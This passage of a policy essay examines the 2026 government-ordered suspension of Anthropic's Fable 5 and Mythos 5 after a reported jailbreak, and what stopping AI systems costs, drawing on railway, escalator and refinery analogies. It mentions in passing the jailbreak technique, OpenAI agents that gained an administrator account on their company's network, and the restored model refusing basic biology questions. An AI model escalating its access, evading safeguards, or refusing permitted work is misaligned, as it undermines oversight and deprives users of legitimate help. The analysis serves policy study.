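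Anthropic's other models kept running. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, says new sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available. Open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error, and software that sent requests directly to Fable 5 stopped getting answers.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little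 longer.

This was close to a single-person stop. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order. A letter of this kind doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. The order also had no expiry date, so the models stayed off until the department that had stopped them reversed its decision.

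### Why the dispute stayed open

Officials acted after learning that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people conduct cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* says they learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, which set off a "frenzied process" inside the administration. The administration claims that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concern, according to Axios. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

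Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It understood the technique to amount to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also objected more broadly that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

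Anthropic later tested its claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, and officials also had to worry about what else the same technique might unlock in a model that was three days old. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the model's unique abilities, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

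Most of this evidence comes from the company that lost its product. The government could have responded to it, but had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler at a budget hearing about how his agency used its powers, but the hearing was a poor substitute for a review of the evidence.

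How the stop ended doesn't settle the argument either. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. Supporters of the order can credit it with getting a gap in the safeguards closed, while critics can argue that the gap was harmless and closing it made things worse for users.

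Nor had anyone agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, which is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposes to score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

A reviewer who has to choose the standard after a stop largely determines the verdict. If Anthropic's tests are sound, someone who judges the June jailbreak mainly on the first point will probably call the stop wrongful, but someone who thinks officials should act whenever they don't yet know the answer to the second may call it reasonable.

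A stop may also be justified for some users and wrongful for others. Even if the government had good grounds for keeping foreign nationals away from the models, American users lost access too, and it had not claimed that they were a danger. A stop can also be reasonable given what officials knew that Friday afternoon, even if two weeks of tests later show that it was unnecessary. Anyone who orders a stop should therefore record the evidence at the time, so that later reviewers don't judge the decision by what people learned afterwards.

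### What Fable 5's users lost

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured the stop's effect by comparing 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. She tracked the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the stop. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero.

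The developers didn't slow down either. They proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the stop and 5.2 after access returned. Most had moved to Opus 4.8, which was named in about three-quarters of their changes during the stop. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on the standard coding test that Hua uses for comparison, but it seems to have been good enough for their work.

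This is the best available evidence that a long stop of a leading model can do its users little harm, but it comes from a case where harm was likely to be small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have built anything important on it. Hua also left out the first weekend, when broken sessions and failed requests would have done most of their damage, because changes proposed just after the switch might contain code written before it. The developers approved 95% of the sampled changes themselves, so the figures show that they considered the work finished but are weak evidence of its quality.

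Some effects outlasted the stop. Before it, 82% of the group's changes named Fable 5, but in the two weeks after its return only 27% did. Anthropic may have lost many of these users for good, although price may also have contributed, since subscribers had to pay extra for the model after 7 July. *Fable's return and fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

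### Trains, escalators and refineries

Late on 25 August 2023, somebody stopped about twenty trains near Szczecin in north-western Poland by broadcasting false emergency signals. Polish trains brake when their radios receive a particular sequence of three tones. The tones travel over an open frequency with no check on who is sending them, so anyone with a cheap transmitter could imitate the signal. The railway said passengers had been in no danger, and services resumed within hours. There were more false signals elsewhere that weekend, and police arrested two Polish men.

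The radio-stop has no authentication because a railway worker who sees a lorry on the line has no time to enter a password. That lack of authentication did little harm in this case because a stationary train is usually safe, provided that controllers hold back the trains behind it. But Poland was a main route for military aid to Ukraine, and somebody who knew when an urgent shipment was due could have done more harm with the same equipment.

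Stopping an escalator is riskier for the people on it, who can fall if the steps halt suddenly. Perez describes a gentler "glide stop" that Washington's transit authority used when there was no emergency. It brings an escalator to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The authority also avoided publicising its emergency buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. London relies on a fine for anyone who uses an emergency system without reasonable cause, which discourages pranks while keeping the button visible to people who need it.

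Suddenly stopping a chemical plant or refinery can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance, and automatic systems carry out much of it. Under American workplace-safety law, even a court that halts work because of an imminent danger must let people shut the plant down in a "safe and orderly manner". The June directive to Anthropic took effect at once. That was tolerable for a model that mostly answered questions and wrote code, but an immediate stop would be reckless for a model that was running a refinery.

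After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. An employee who smells gas may not know what closing a valve will do, and may need to alert an operator elsewhere who does. One person still gives the order, so no quorum is needed and the procedure adds only the length of a conversation. But the operator can dismiss a good recommendation, much as OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that nobody needed to stop a test run whose agents were already communicating with one another.

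### What decides the cost for an AI system

The cost of a stop has a part that doesn't depend on its length and a part that does. As a rough rule,

C = A + r × t

where C is the total cost, A is the damage done by the halt itself, r is the loss per hour while users go without the service, and t is the number of hours until they have a working one again. A passenger who falls on an escalator belongs to A, and a delayed train to r × t.

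For AI agents, A consists mostly of unfinished actions. Suppose an agent is replacing a company's firewall rules and somebody stops it after it has deleted the old rules but before it has added the new ones. Depending on the firewall, the network is now open to everyone or closed to everyone. Perez points out that a halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which other systems may still carry out. The operator can reduce A by letting the agent finish its current step, as a controlled stop does for a machine, but an agent that is doing harm can then do a little more. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few seconds to finish or reverse the step and then cut the agent off regardless.

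The hourly loss, r, depends on how many services rely on the system and how badly they need it. The developer may not know either of these things. For example, a hospital might buy scheduling software whose supplier sends requests to an AI model, and the developer would see only the supplier's account. Customers may not know how much they rely on the model either. After the June withdrawal, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for Fable 5 in their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems, and to check which model their software would switch to next.

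A good fallback can bring r close to zero, as Opus 4.8 seems to have done for Hua's developers, but it has to work when somebody needs it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.8 would answer any question that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded 1,945 blocked questions, and the switch did not happen for any of them. That test covered refusals in one particular set-up, not the June stop, but a company that had relied on the documentation would have had no fallback. An operator should also check that the fallback can handle the extra load, because everyone who loses a popular model will look for another one at once.

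Users can be without a service for much longer than the stop lasts. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computers and takes down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent takes moments, but the plants need days to recover.

The cost also depends on how much the operator halts.

| What stops | What people lose | What limits the loss |
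|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its current task, and possibly a half-finished change | A safe point to stop at, and a log of what the agent has done |
| One training run | Computing time, and progress since the last saved copy | Frequent saving |
| One model for all users | Every service that relies on it, all at once | A fallback that customers have tested |

A training run is usually the cheapest of the three to stop for its size, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and saves its progress every hour. A needless four-hour stop wastes about $167,000 of computing time, plus at most another $42,000 to repeat work done since the last save. That is a large loss for an engineer to explain, but a company that can fund such a run can absorb it. Stopping a single agent normally costs even less, unless that agent guards the network or allocates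 a city's power.

### Allowing for critical infrastructure

Two American bills address the risk that shutting down an AI system could disrupt critical infrastructure. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down completely. A developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to take that risk into account "as appropriate". The draft AI Kill Switch Act mentions the risk only as something to consider when writing the general rules.

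An advantage of SB 1047 is that the developer would consider current conditions, such as whether a power company was relying on the model during a heatwave. But an engineer with ten minutes to act can't call every customer, and one who worries about breaking the law might delay a badly needed stop. The bill did not forbid shutdowns that would disrupt infrastructure, or explain how to weigh the disruption against the danger of leaving the model on.

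The draft Act is closer to the practice in factories and refineries, where engineers plan for a stop in advance. Its weakness is that general rules go out of date as customers find new uses for a model. Either duty would work better if developers kept a current list of the critical services that rely on each model, with a contact and a tested fallback for each. The person ordering a stop could then warn those services or switch them over first, if it was safe to delay the stop.

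### When a short stop does lasting harm

Supporters of single-person stops reply that an operator can limit the loss in advance by restricting what one keyholder can halt and making each stop expire automatically. The cost formula supports this for many systems. Suppose a halt does $100,000 of damage at once and then costs $50,000 an hour. A four-hour stop costs $300,000, while a 19-day stop, as long as the June withdrawal, costs about $22.9 million. In the strictest case of the earlier break-even table, where a lone keyholder also makes honest mistakes, an override was worth having if a wrongful stop cost less than $3.6 million, a condition that only the four-hour stop meets.

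However, an expiry date limits only t, not the damage done by the halt itself. The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally damaging.

A credential that can only stop an AI system can still help someone read or change data. Suppose a company uses an AI system to detect and block intruders. A thief with a stolen stop-only credential halts it for four hours and copies the customer database in the first hour. The system comes back on schedule, but the customers' data is no longer secret. A fast attacker can do a lot in four hours. OpenAI's agents needed less than five hours to get from the first alarm on 19 July to an administrator account on the company's network.

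The average cost of a wrongful stop understates the cost of a malicious one, because an attacker chooses the moment. Suppose an hour without the defensive system costs $10,000 on an ordinary day and $60 million during a serious attack, and that one hour in every 10,000 falls during such an attack. An honest mistake at a random time then costs about $16,000 an hour on average. A malicious stop costs $60 million, because whoever makes it will wait for a serious attack or start one. That exceeds the $41 million limit in the most favourable row of the break-even comparison with 20-minute approvals, so an override that seems worth having at the average cost may not be.

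For two weeks, the June withdrawal left trusted organisations without Mythos 5, which had been helping them protect their software. Axios writes that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but gives no figures. Losing a tool that looks for flaws does harm slowly, as some flaws stay open a fortnight longer, whereas losing one that blocks attacks in progress could be disastrous within minutes. Defenders can protect themselves by keeping a model on their own computers, where nobody else can switch it off. Hugging Face used a model this way when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

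In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. According to Perez, the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. That shutdown was much less dangerous than running the plant with safety controllers that an attacker could disable.

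An operator could require a second person's approval to stop a defensive system, but that would delay the stop if the system began to misbehave. It may be better for the stop to trigger a simpler defence, such as blocking all outside connections until the system is running again. A thief who used the stop credential would then interrupt the company's business for a few hours, but could not connect to the network from outside.
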